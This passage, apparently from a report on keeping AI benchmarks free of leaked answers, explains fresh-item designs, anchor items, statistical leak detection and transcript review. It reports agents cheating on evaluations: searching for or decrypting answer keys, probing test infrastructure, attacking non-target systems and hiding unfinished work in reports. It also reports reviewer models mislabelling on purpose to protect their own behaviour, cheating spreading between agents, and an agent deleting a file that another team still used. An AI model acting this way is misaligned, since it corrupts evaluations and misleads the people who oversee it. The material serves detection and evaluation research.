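The average loss was 28.6 points. In the paper's results, two models lost less than 25 points and none lost more than 36, although its summary gives a range of 25 to 40. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place to sixth.

To check whether the new questions were harder, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not helped to write them. These people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This is good evidence that difficulty doesn't explain most of the drop, though questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. For example, the one search service the agents used may have covered recent, obscure pages poorly. The comparison also can't separate the effect of leaked answers from that of general knowledge.

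*EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a similar benchmark, uses AI agents to write its questions, but its designers plan only one update a year because fresh facts are scarce and generating questions is expensive. At each update, they will remove questions that most leading models can answer without the web. LiveBrowseComp's dataset is on Hugging Face, where Claude Opus 4.6 found a copy of the BrowseComp answers, so an agent that recognises the test could search for the dataset there.

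### Items from a template

A generator fills a template with random values and uses the same values to work out the answer. One template in LiveBench produces logic puzzles. In one, three people stand in a line, each with a different food, nationality and hobby, and the solver must use three clues to find the Thai person's hobby. A tester can generate new puzzles for every run, so answers from an earlier run are useless.

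Most generators start from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same puzzles and answers. If the harness uses a default seed, an agent with the generator's code can reproduce the whole answer key, much as the ExploitGym agents computed their flags. A secret seed has to be long and random, because an agent could find a short one by trial and error, just as it could recover a short answer from its hash.

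A secret seed doesn't stop anyone from learning the template. The example puzzle has only 216 possible arrangements (six orders for each of three attributes), and an agent with a command line can write a program that checks them all. The same program solves every similar puzzle. This isn't cheating, but the score no longer shows whether the model can reason through the clues. A developer can also train a model on thousands of generated puzzles. White and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier study that changed the numbers in existing mathematics problems. They say the new versions were still very similar to what models had trained on.

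Combining a template with fresh material doesn't always protect the answer. In another LiveBench task, a program adds random misspellings to the abstract of a recent paper, and the model has to correct them. The misspellings are new, but the answer is the original abstract, which an agent with web access can find.

### Questions about the future

An agent can't steal the outcome of an event that hasn't happened, even with full access to the web. The tester writes a question with a clear rule for settling it, records the agent's forecast, and waits. A common way to score a yes/no forecast is the Brier score:

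score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

The main drawback of forecasting questions is the wait, because if a question takes six months to settle, newer models may have replaced the one that answered it. Questions that settle within a week give faster results but measure only short-range forecasting. The tester also needs many unrelated questions, because one surprising election could decide a dozen forecasts. An agent with web access might also be able to influence some outcomes, such as how often people download a piece of software.

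Testers can avoid the wait by asking about events that happened after the model's cutoff but before the test. *Proof of Time* (2026) similarly asks models to judge scientific ideas, then compares their judgements with later signals such as citations and awards. Because the answers already exist at test time, the tester has to keep the agent away from them, which *Proof of Time* does by limiting models to a frozen set of evidence.

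### Solutions that a program can check

Some solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, but finding such a grid was an unsolved problem until 2026. Epoch AI included the problem in its collection of open problems and in August recorded a solution by three people working with Anthropic's Claude.

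When a program can check solutions to a problem directly, the tester stores that program instead of an answer. An agent could use the program to test as many guesses as it liked. Such guessing would reveal a hashed answer, but it does no harm here if the program is sound, because any guess that passes is a real solution.

The checking program may not be reliable, though. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. Checkers can also be too lenient. HorizonMath, another collection of mostly unsolved problems, accepts some formulas if they match a known numerical value closely enough. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), the paper that introduced it, acknowledges that even a match to 20 decimal digits isn't a proof. An AI model screens the solutions for forbidden shortcuts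 and may miss some. Epoch AI counts a solution towards its main results only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026).

Most open problems ask for a proof, not an object such as a grid. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean to test agents on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. An agent may either prove or disprove each conjecture, so false ones are still fair tasks. The agent works without a network connection, and only the text of its proof goes to a separate machine for checking.

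Even a perfect proof checker can't detect a Lean statement that differs from what the mathematician meant. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested models on 492 lesser-known conjectures. One checker accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of them. A second checker lowered the total to 144 by rejecting five solutions because the Lean statements were defective and accepting two that the first checker had run out of resources to check. Adamczewski thinks other statements in the set are probably wrong too. Bloom reviewed every Erdős problem statement that a program had translated into Lean.

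Some problems listed as open may also already have published answers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that its maintainers have reclassified 17 of 100 open statements as solved, including three that mathematicians had already settled in published work that an agent could have looked up.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, with one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture. Four other models solved none, so the test couldn't rank those four. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by October 29. Many of those solutions were in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

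Each published proof is now an answer key that an agent could copy, and the checker would accept the copy. None of the models that Epoch AI had tested by then could have learned the proofs in training, because their published cutoffs were in June or earlier. For later models, Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping the conjectures solved before a model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. A model trained on data up to the end of October would be tested on 51 conjectures. Every earlier model would score zero on these, since nobody had solved them, so the comparison could show that the new model was better but not by how much.

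### Comparing scores on different items

Replacing items makes scores hard to compare across versions, because the new items may be harder or easier. White and colleagues replace the oldest and easiest tasks first, which lowers scores even if the models stay the same. After two updates, the average score of models tested on every version was about 1.2% lower. The models' ranking hardly changed, but the updates changed only about 9% and 13% of the questions, so this is weak evidence that new questions rank models as the old ones did.

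Examination bodies deal with this by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions of a test. The old questions in the German medical entrance test can serve as anchors. Suppose a benchmark has 80 regular items and 20 anchors, and in October the tester replaces the regular items but keeps the anchors. For simplicity, assume the items within each group are equally hard.

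| | Regular items | Anchor items |
|---|---|---|
| March's models | 50% | 50% |
| October's models | 50% | 73% |

The anchors are the same as before, so the rise from 50% to 73% on them suggests that the models have become more able. In the Rasch model, that rise corresponds to one unit of ability, so October's models are one unit more able than March's. Since they still scored only 50% on the new regular items, those items must be one unit harder than the old ones, which is why the regular scores alone don't show the improvement.

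Now suppose that October's models are no better than March's and the new items are no harder, but the answers to nine anchors have leaked. The models pass those nine and half of the other 11, for a score of 14.5 out of 20, or about 73%. The table looks the same, but both of the tester's conclusions are wrong.

The error also persists after the leak ends, because the tester has recorded the October items as one unit harder than they are. If a model that doesn't cheat and has the same ability as March's models takes those items next spring, it will score 50%, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it is one unit better than they were. If some of the October items become the anchors for the next version, that version's items will have the same error even if no more answers leak. Models that took the same regular items can still be compared on those items, but every comparison with March's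 models will be wrong by one unit.

Anchors need more protection than any other items because the tester has to keep reusing them. Testers of AI models can also check the anchors by rerunning March's models on October's regular items. If the items are one unit harder, the old models should score about 27%. If they score 50%, the items are no harder and the anchors gave a wrong result. White and colleagues planned to keep 40 to 50 models on their leaderboard and run them on the new questions each month. Reruns can be expensive for long agent tasks. One run of GPT-6 Astra on the 68 Erdős conjectures cost roughly $20,000.

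## Detecting leaked items from patterns in results

A testing body can suspect a leak from the results alone, before anyone has found a stolen file or a list of questions online. Candidates answer leaked items correctly more often than before, and those who have seen the items do better on them than on the rest of the test. Some methods use these patterns to find leaked items, and others to find the people who benefited. A benchmark owner could use either kind without access to the model or the machines it runs on. But most of these methods rely on results from thousands of candidates who differ from one another, and AI models are few and often alike.

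### Items that get easier

Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, adapted a method from industrial quality control. The testing body keeps re-estimating an item's difficulty from new results and checks whether it has drifted. The method uses a running total called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. A common form is

new sum = max(0, old sum + z − 0.5)

Here z is the difference between the latest pass rate and the expected one, measured in standard errors (the typical size of a difference that arises by chance). Subtracting 0.5 each time stops ordinary fluctuations from adding up. The testing body flags the item when the sum reaches a limit such as 4.

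Suppose a leak raises an item's pass rate by 1.5 standard errors. A testing body that checked each sitting separately and required a rise of 3 standard errors would have only a 7% chance of noticing the leak at any one sitting. The running sum grows by about 1 per sitting, so it reaches 4 after about four sittings.

*Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* describes a version that looks for items that have become both easier and worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones. Leaked items separate candidates less well because weak candidates who know the answer also pass. Zimmermann and colleagues saw both changes in their simulated leak, and results on the leaked items also became more closely linked to results on other items than ability could explain. In Glas's simulations in *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*, the running sum and two related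 tests had moderate to good power to detect shifts in an item's difficulty.

### Limiting the share of leaked items in a pool

Running sums treat each item separately, so they don't estimate how many leaked items remain in the pool. Chen, Lee and Li (2020), in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing*, designed a method that does. It flags as few items as possible while keeping the expected share of leaked items among the rest below a limit:

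1. Include some items that nobody has seen before, and use them to estimate the candidates' average ability.
2. Predict the pass rate for each older item from that ability. Call the difference between the actual and predicted rates X, measured in standard errors.
3. Update the probability that each item has leaked.
4. Sort the items from least to most suspicious. Starting with the least suspicious, keep as many as possible without letting their average probability exceed the limit, and flag the rest for review.

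The first two steps are needed because raw pass rates alone would make every item look leaked if an unusually strong group took the test. AI testers have this problem whenever a better model comes out.

For the third step, the testing body has to assume a chance ρ that each use leaks the item, and a number of standard errors μ by which a leak would raise X. From the item's second use onwards, the update is

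U = (1 + previous U) / (1 − ρ) × exp(μX − μ²/2)

probability of a leak = U / (U + 1/ρ)

U starts at 0. Suppose ρ is 0.05, so an item lasts 20 uses on average before it leaks, and μ is 2. If X is 2.5 at the second use, U is about 21 and the probability of a leak is 51%. If X is then 2 at the third use, the probability rises to 90%.

For example, suppose the fourth step is applied to five items with leak probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 2% and 40%, and the limit is 1%. The first four average 0.9%, so the testing body keeps them and flags the fifth. The item at 2% stays because the limit applies to the average.

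Chen, Lee and Li tested the method on a simulated pool of 500 items, with 50 used at each sitting and a 1% limit on the leaked share of unflagged items. When leaks raised X by only one to two standard errors, that share settled at the limit, but typically about 80% of the flagged items had not leaked.

A more realistic simulation had 1,001 to 3,000 candidates per sitting, of whom 5% to 10% knew the answer to any given leaked item. When the method had the exact leak rates, it typically flagged fewer than three items at a time, with no false alarms. Leaked items made up at most 1.3% of the unflagged items, slightly over the limit. Usually, only plausible ranges for the leak rates are available. With those ranges, the leaked share of unflagged items typically stayed below 0.4%, but up to 73% of flagged items were false alarms. The method still flagged fewer than seven items per sitting, few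 enough for people to review.

### When the candidates are models

These methods lose most of their power when only a few models are tested. Suppose honest candidates pass an item half the time, and 7.5% of 2,000 candidates have the answer. The pass rate rises by 3.75 points, or 3.4 standard errors, which is easy to detect. If one of eleven agents has the answer, the expected rise is larger, at 4.5 points, but the standard error is 15 points, so the rise is indistinguishable from chance.

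Better statistics only partly solve the problem. *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* (2022) reports that, for a test combining answers with response times, about 20 people with preknowledge were enough to expose even the easier, less discriminating items. The repair benchmark described earlier has fewer than 20 agents in total.

Even a large collection of models is a small sample for this purpose. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, then split the models into two halves and estimated each item's discrimination separately in each. On one benchmark, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. Adding mild assumptions about plausible values raised this to 68%.

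Examination bodies also look for items that are unusually easy for one group of candidates compared with equally able candidates outside it. AI models can most naturally be grouped by family, or by whether they were trained before or after a benchmark's release. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tried grouping by date. For 9 of 11 benchmarks, none of the models in a set of 12 was old enough to be clean. A set of 69 had a few clean models, but they were so weak that the sign of the estimated effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, depended on how the researchers weighted the items. Grouping by family would have a similar weakness, since a company's models may share real strengths as well as leaked data.

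A real jump in ability can also look like a leak. Comparing results with those on fresh items accounts for general improvement, but not for improvement on only some kinds of items. If a new model has learned to use a debugging tool, it may pass a dozen more items that need one, and a method that assumes a single ability will flag those items as possible leaks. That assumption can fit models badly. On the safety benchmarks, one underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%.

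Unlike examination bodies, AI testers can keep an old model and its harness unchanged and rerun it on the same items every few months. The model can't improve or learn leaked items in training. If it suddenly passes an item far more often, someone has probably published the answer where the agent can find it, or something else in the environment has changed. A rise in the pass rate from 40% to 70%, with 50 runs each time, is about 3.2 standard errors.

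This check only works if the provider is still running the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues showed that testers can often confirm this by comparing answers with an earlier record. Using 500 chosen items per service, they correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

### Unusual patterns of right and wrong answers

An honest candidate tends to pass the easier items and fail the harder ones. If someone does the reverse, they may have had the answers to some hard items. A simple measure, known as U1, counts the pairs of items in which the candidate failed the easier one and passed the harder one:

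U1 = (number of such pairs) / (largest number possible with that score)

A candidate who passes 4 of 10 items can have at most 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. If they passed the four easiest items, U1 is 0. If they passed the two easiest and the two hardest, there are 12 such pairs and U1 is 0.5.

Ranger, Schmidt and Wolgast (2020), in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, tested measures like this on students they had induced to cheat. Of the 733 students who took a 20-question mock exam, 66 cheated in one of four ways. Two groups had practised eight of the questions the day before. A third group received a note with all the correct answers during the exam, and the fourth received one with an earlier student's answers.

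U1 averaged 0.26 for honest students. It rose to 0.45 for the first practice group, whose leaked questions were harder than the rest, but only to 0.28 for the second, whose leaked questions were about as hard as the others. It fell to 0.15 for students with the full answer key, because they got nearly every question right and so had very regular results. An agent that copies a whole key would have equally regular results.

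Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar limit when they used a related measure to detect sandbagging in language models, which means behaving differently when tested. They told models to be extremely cautious on every item, only on the kind of harm they handled worst, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the measure caught 90% of runs with caution on one kind of harm and 97% of runs with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of runs with caution on every item.

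Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught most of the runs that the pattern measure missed, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97%. For leaked answers, the same comparison could reveal a model that copied everything, if the tester had a clean earlier result for that model.

### Speed and effort

People who already know an answer usually give it quickly. *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations* therefore treats an unexpectedly fast correct answer as a sign of preknowledge. In the experiment by Ranger and colleagues, the first practice group took 23 seconds on each leaked question, compared with 44 for honest students. The second group took 12 seconds, compared with 31 for honest students. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, measures based on response time could detect about 60% of the first group and 40% of the second.

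Students who received the full answer key took 39 seconds per question, compared with 33 for honest students. They had already answered some questions before they received the key and went back to change them. Counting changed answers detected more than 80% of these students, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

The researchers built a rule that combined response times, changed answers and similar records. It flagged 28 of the 66 cheaters and 7 of the 667 honest students. They tested the rule on the same students they had used to build it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

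Chen, Lu and Moustaki (2019), in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data*, used answers and times from the licensing exam with leaked items mentioned earlier. The organisers suspected 41 of the 1,624 candidates. The statistical model adds a bonus to the Rasch formula when a cheat meets a leaked item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty + bonus)))

The researchers estimated the bonus at about 0.9, which would raise a 50% chance of success to 71%. They did not give the model any information about whom or what the organisers suspected. Using answers alone, it ranked a random suspect above a random other candidate 87% of the time, and adding response times raised this to 89%. Ranking by total score achieved this only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some of the organisers' suspicions may be wrong, so these figures are approximate.

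The closest equivalent for agents is the number of tokens or steps in a run. Agents differ in how much they write, so a tester could compare each run with the same model's other runs on that item. A very short run might mean the model had memorized the answer or quickly found it in a file.

An agent that searches for the answer key can use far more tokens than usual, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in one of the runs in which it decrypted the BrowseComp answers. Testers should therefore check unusually long runs as well as short ones. But a long run is only weak evidence of cheating, because an agent that is trying to solve the problem legitimately also works longer when it is stuck.

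### Shared wrong answers

When two students give the same wrong answers, one may have copied from the other, or both may have used the same faulty key. Shared right answers are weaker evidence, because both students may know the subject. This inference depends on honest students mostly making different mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes without copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random, and 42% on the second, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from different companies agreed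 on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Sometimes almost every model makes the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 did on each of six others. In a human exam, this would be strong evidence that an answer key containing errors had leaked.

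Shared error patterns can have more mundane causes than leaked items. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern across 24 models, beyond overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended on a single small model. Ali also found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it answered each question independently, but links appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same example questions.

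This idea may work better for agents if testers compare many runs of one model. If the agent usually fails a group of hard items but passes them together in a few runs, it may have found an answer key in those runs. Testers would first have to check that settings shared by those runs don't explain the passes.

### Old items and matched new ones

The most useful comparison for AI models is between items that may have leaked and secure items of the same kind. Sinharay (2017), in *Detection of Item Preknowledge Using Likelihood Ratio Test and Score Test*, developed two such tests for human candidates. A simple version for models divides the gap in scores by its standard error:

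z = (old score − new score) / √(old × (1 − old)/n₁ + new × (1 − new)/n₂)

In this formula, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of old and new items. Suppose a model solves 82% of 200 old items and 70% of 200 matched new ones. The gap is 12 points and its standard error is 4.2 points, so z is about 2.8. If the two sets were equally hard and nothing had leaked, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the old items' favour only about once in 440 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 20 points.

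If the model always passes leaked items and would otherwise pass 70%, a 12-point gap between old and new items means that about 40% of the old items had leaked. Smaller leaks are easy to miss. With 200 items of each kind and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would detect a leak only about half the time if a quarter of the old items had leaked, and about one time in six if a tenth had.

Running each of 200 items ten times measures the model's success on those items more precisely, but the sample is still 200 items, and the new ones may be harder by chance. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, likewise count repeated answers to an item as a single observation.

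Researchers had already used matched items to test for training contamination. Before 2025, some researchers searched training data for copies of test items, but outsiders rarely have access to that data, and the search misses reworded copies. Others checked whether a model assigned suspiciously high probability to the wording of test items. In 2024 Scale AI instead wrote GSM1k, a set of about 1,000 new grade-school mathematics problems, to match the published GSM8K. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both sets.

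None of these tests showed how large a leak it could have missed. Shihab and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 25 models in which contamination detectors were right in only 201 of 335 audits. Newer work therefore measures a detector's power on known leaks before relying on it. Their approximate formula for the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detection, with 5% false alarms, is

items needed = (2.49 / (share leaked × separation))²

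Separation is the number of standard deviations by which seeing an item shifts the detector's score for it. If separation is 1 and a tenth of the items have leaked, the tester needs about 620 items, according to the formula. In the researchers' trials, the formula's recommendations failed in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks. They had more success simulating the exact test in advance.

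Xiao and Cheng tested a detector on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test items. The detector compared each model's results on original questions with its results on reworded ones. Training on the test set raised the gap between the two by an average of 19 points. The detector caught 62% to 75% of the models trained on original questions, depending on how heavily they had been trained. It flagged no clean models, but only two were tested.

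On HellaSwag, rewording made the questions harder, so even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded versions. To keep this from distorting the comparison, the researchers subtracted a clean model's score gap from every other model's. The detector also missed models trained on the reworded questions, and detecting those models required a third set of newly written items.

The same correction would weaken the evidence in the example above. If a model that can't have seen the old items scores 75% on them and 70% on the new ones, five of the 12 points probably reflect difficulty, which leaves seven. Because the clean model's scores are uncertain too, those seven points are only about 1.1 standard errors if the two models' results are independent. Results on the same items are usually related, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger, but still much weaker than the original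 2.8 standard errors.

Xiao and Cheng found that leaks had hardly affected the ranking of 47 public models. No model moved more than three places when tested on reworded questions. They conclude that most contamination raises all models' scores by similar amounts. This probably doesn't extend to runtime lookup, which varies much more between models and harnesses. Cursor's ranking changed when it blocked access to the answers.

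An agent with web access may also recognise a reworded question and look up the answer to the original. Matched items for agents therefore need new answers that the tester keeps private.

Private items also make it clearer which results to compare. LSAC's *Research Reports*, from the council behind the American law school admission test, describe a comparison of several statistics for detecting preknowledge. Of the factors studied, uncertainty about which items had leaked hurt detection most. A benchmark owner at least knows which items have never been public, although agents won't have found the answers to all the public ones.

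### How many flagged runs really cheated

A detector can catch most cheating even when most of the runs it flags are false alarms. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of 10,000 runs, and a detector flags 90% of those runs and 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 runs with cheating and 198 without.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 288 |

Only 90 of the 288 flagged runs, or about 31%, involved cheating. The other 198 were honest. Honest runs are so much more common that flagging 2% of them produces more flags than catching 90% of the cheating runs.

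The share of flagged runs that involve cheating depends heavily on how common cheating is overall. At the 0.3% rate that CAISI found on Cybench, only 12% of flagged runs would involve cheating. At a 10% rate, 83% would. A tester therefore needs a rough estimate of the cheating rate before interpreting a flag, and can get one by carefully reading a random sample of runs.

The student experiment has the same limitation. The combined rule flagged 35 students, of whom 28 (80%) had cheated, in a group where 9% had cheated overall. If only 1% had cheated, about 29% of the flagged students would have been cheats.

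When cheating is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching more cheats does. In the example, catching every cheat would raise that share only from 31% to 34%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%.

A second detector can have a similar effect. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first detector's, it would also flag 81 of the 90 cheats and only about 4 of the 198 honest runs, so 95% of the runs flagged twice would have cheated. But two detectors that rely on unusual token counts would tend to flag the same honest runs. A better second check uses different evidence, such as what the agent did during the run.

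## Finding leaks in transcripts and with planted traps

A transcript is usually the best evidence of how an agent got an answer, because it normally records every page and file the agent opened. Testers can also set traps, such as a false answer key, that make some kinds of cheating obvious from the result alone.

### Reviewing every run

In an early case study, AISI collected 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 security tasks. Many were more than 10,000 words long. The researchers read a sample, then used keyword searches and another language model to search more widely for the same patterns. They found that one model had refused to do the work in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score was a poor guide to its ability. Transcript review can therefore also reveal scores that are too low.

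Reading a sample is a poor way to find rare cheating. If agents cheat in 0.3% of runs, as in CAISI's Cybench results, a tester who reads 100 random transcripts has a 26% chance of seeing even one case. For a 95% chance, the tester would have to read about 1,000. Testers therefore have a language model read every run:

1. They write a definition of cheating for the benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count.
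2. A reviewer model reads each transcript and flags suspicious runs.
3. People check the flagged runs and record their verdicts.
4. The testers estimate how much cheating the reviewer model missed.
5. They revise the definition and repeat the process.

CAISI found it useful to start with reviewer models that flag too much, for example by asking them to flag every internet search. People can discard false alarms later, but they won't see a kind of cheating that the models never flag. CAISI also had several models review the same run. Where they disagreed, the definition of cheating was often unclear and needed rewriting. Its final system still combines several models' verdicts because any single model sometimes makes mistakes.

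The reviewer models made fewer mistakes when CAISI told them whether the agent had passed and what the intended solution was. Without the solution, they often mistook honest work for cheating in security tasks, where designers hide flags in many different ways. But giving a reviewer model the solution creates another copy of the answer key to protect. CAISI suggests that benchmark designers share solution files only on request. The reviewer models also raised fewer false alarms after CAISI rewrote its prompts to state the task rules it meant to enforce.

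CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with AISI on building and validating such systems. It also introduces Inspect Scout, an open-source transcript analysis tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs.

Testers can estimate how much cheating a reviewer model misses by running it on transcripts in which they know the agent cheated. They can also read a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. If they read 300 and find no cheating, the rate among unflagged runs is probably below 1%. There could still be nearly 100 missed cases in 10,000 unflagged runs.

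*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a model judge with human review on programming tasks that were easy to cheat on. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A model judge can still have trouble with borderline cases.

Reviewer models may also knowingly give wrong labels. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026) describes Claude-based judges that did so in up to 86% of cases when the correct label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. That was a special situation, but it is a reason to compare a reviewer model's verdicts with human ones, including on runs it cleared.

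### AISI's July 2026 results

In July 2026 AISI published cheating rates for five models on its flag-finding security tasks. None of the prompts included instructions to cheat. A reviewer model labelled each run and each action within it. AISI revised the reviewer several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases that people had identified.

茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the rates. Each model had 475 runs.

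| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between the top and bottom models would be about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance.

These rates count attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded, and AISI treats them as lower bounds. Common attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result. As far as it knows, cheating has not inflated those results, though it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

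AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and even when they described the action, they often said it was allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Agents' reports can be unreliable even when no answer key is involved. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files, then compared their final reports with their transcripts. In two thirds of runs, the agent hadn't opened every file, and in about four fifths of those it didn't tell the user.

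Reading the model's reasoning helped AISI in some cases but not others. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote any reasoning for the action that counted as cheating. In other transcripts, a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took it.

Reasoning may be more revealing in other settings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman adds that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, so a reviewer looking only for admissions of guilt would miss many of them. Testers need to look at what the agent did as well as how it explained itself.

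### Searching across many runs

Some evidence only becomes clear when a tester compares runs. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system they built to do this. Meerkat sorts transcripts into groups and subgroups of similar runs, then gives them to an AI agent with a written description of the violation to look for. The agent compares runs, investigates the suspicious groups and scores each transcript.

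Meerkat examined 364 transcripts from the top-ranked entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had a pass rate of 81.8%. It found that the harness was giving the model answers in an instruction file. In one run, the file described an earlier failed attempt and gave the answer the scorer had expected. The agent "confirmed" that answer against the same file and submitted it.

Stein and colleagues call this developer cheating, because the agent didn't have to look for anything. When they replaced the results of every run that referred to the instruction file with those of the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put the entry in 14th place. However, the files clearly contained exact answers for only two tasks. Some of the other replaced runs may have received only ordinary advice, so the ten-point drop may overstate the effect of the leaked answers.

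Network isolation and a separate scorer wouldn't have prevented this, because the answers came with the harness. Leaderboard operators have to inspect the files each entry gives its agent, as ARC Prize's staff do when they read the code of outside programs.

Meerkat also found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. Cheating was far more common in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

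Kouremetis concludes that earlier audits greatly underestimated the problem. That may be partly true, but the studies also used different models and conditions. Their percentages don't measure quite the same thing either, since CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs and the other two are shares of successful runs.

Kouremetis also tested whether instructions could stop the cheating. The harshest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure, which could do more harm. Four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, but some of those increases may be due to chance because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

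Comparing runs matters even more when agents can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of them cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. A tester who catches a cheat should therefore remove it from any record that other agents can read, rather than just mark it as rejected.

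### Whether newer models cheat less

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The finding comes from a test of 20 models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results from the AI security company Gray Swan.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each scenario five times. The test counts how often agents tamper with the scorer, reach a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

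| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rate for Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. An improvement seems likely, although the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. Differences between developers matter at least as much as a model's age. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan added in November, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than Opus 5, which came out in July.

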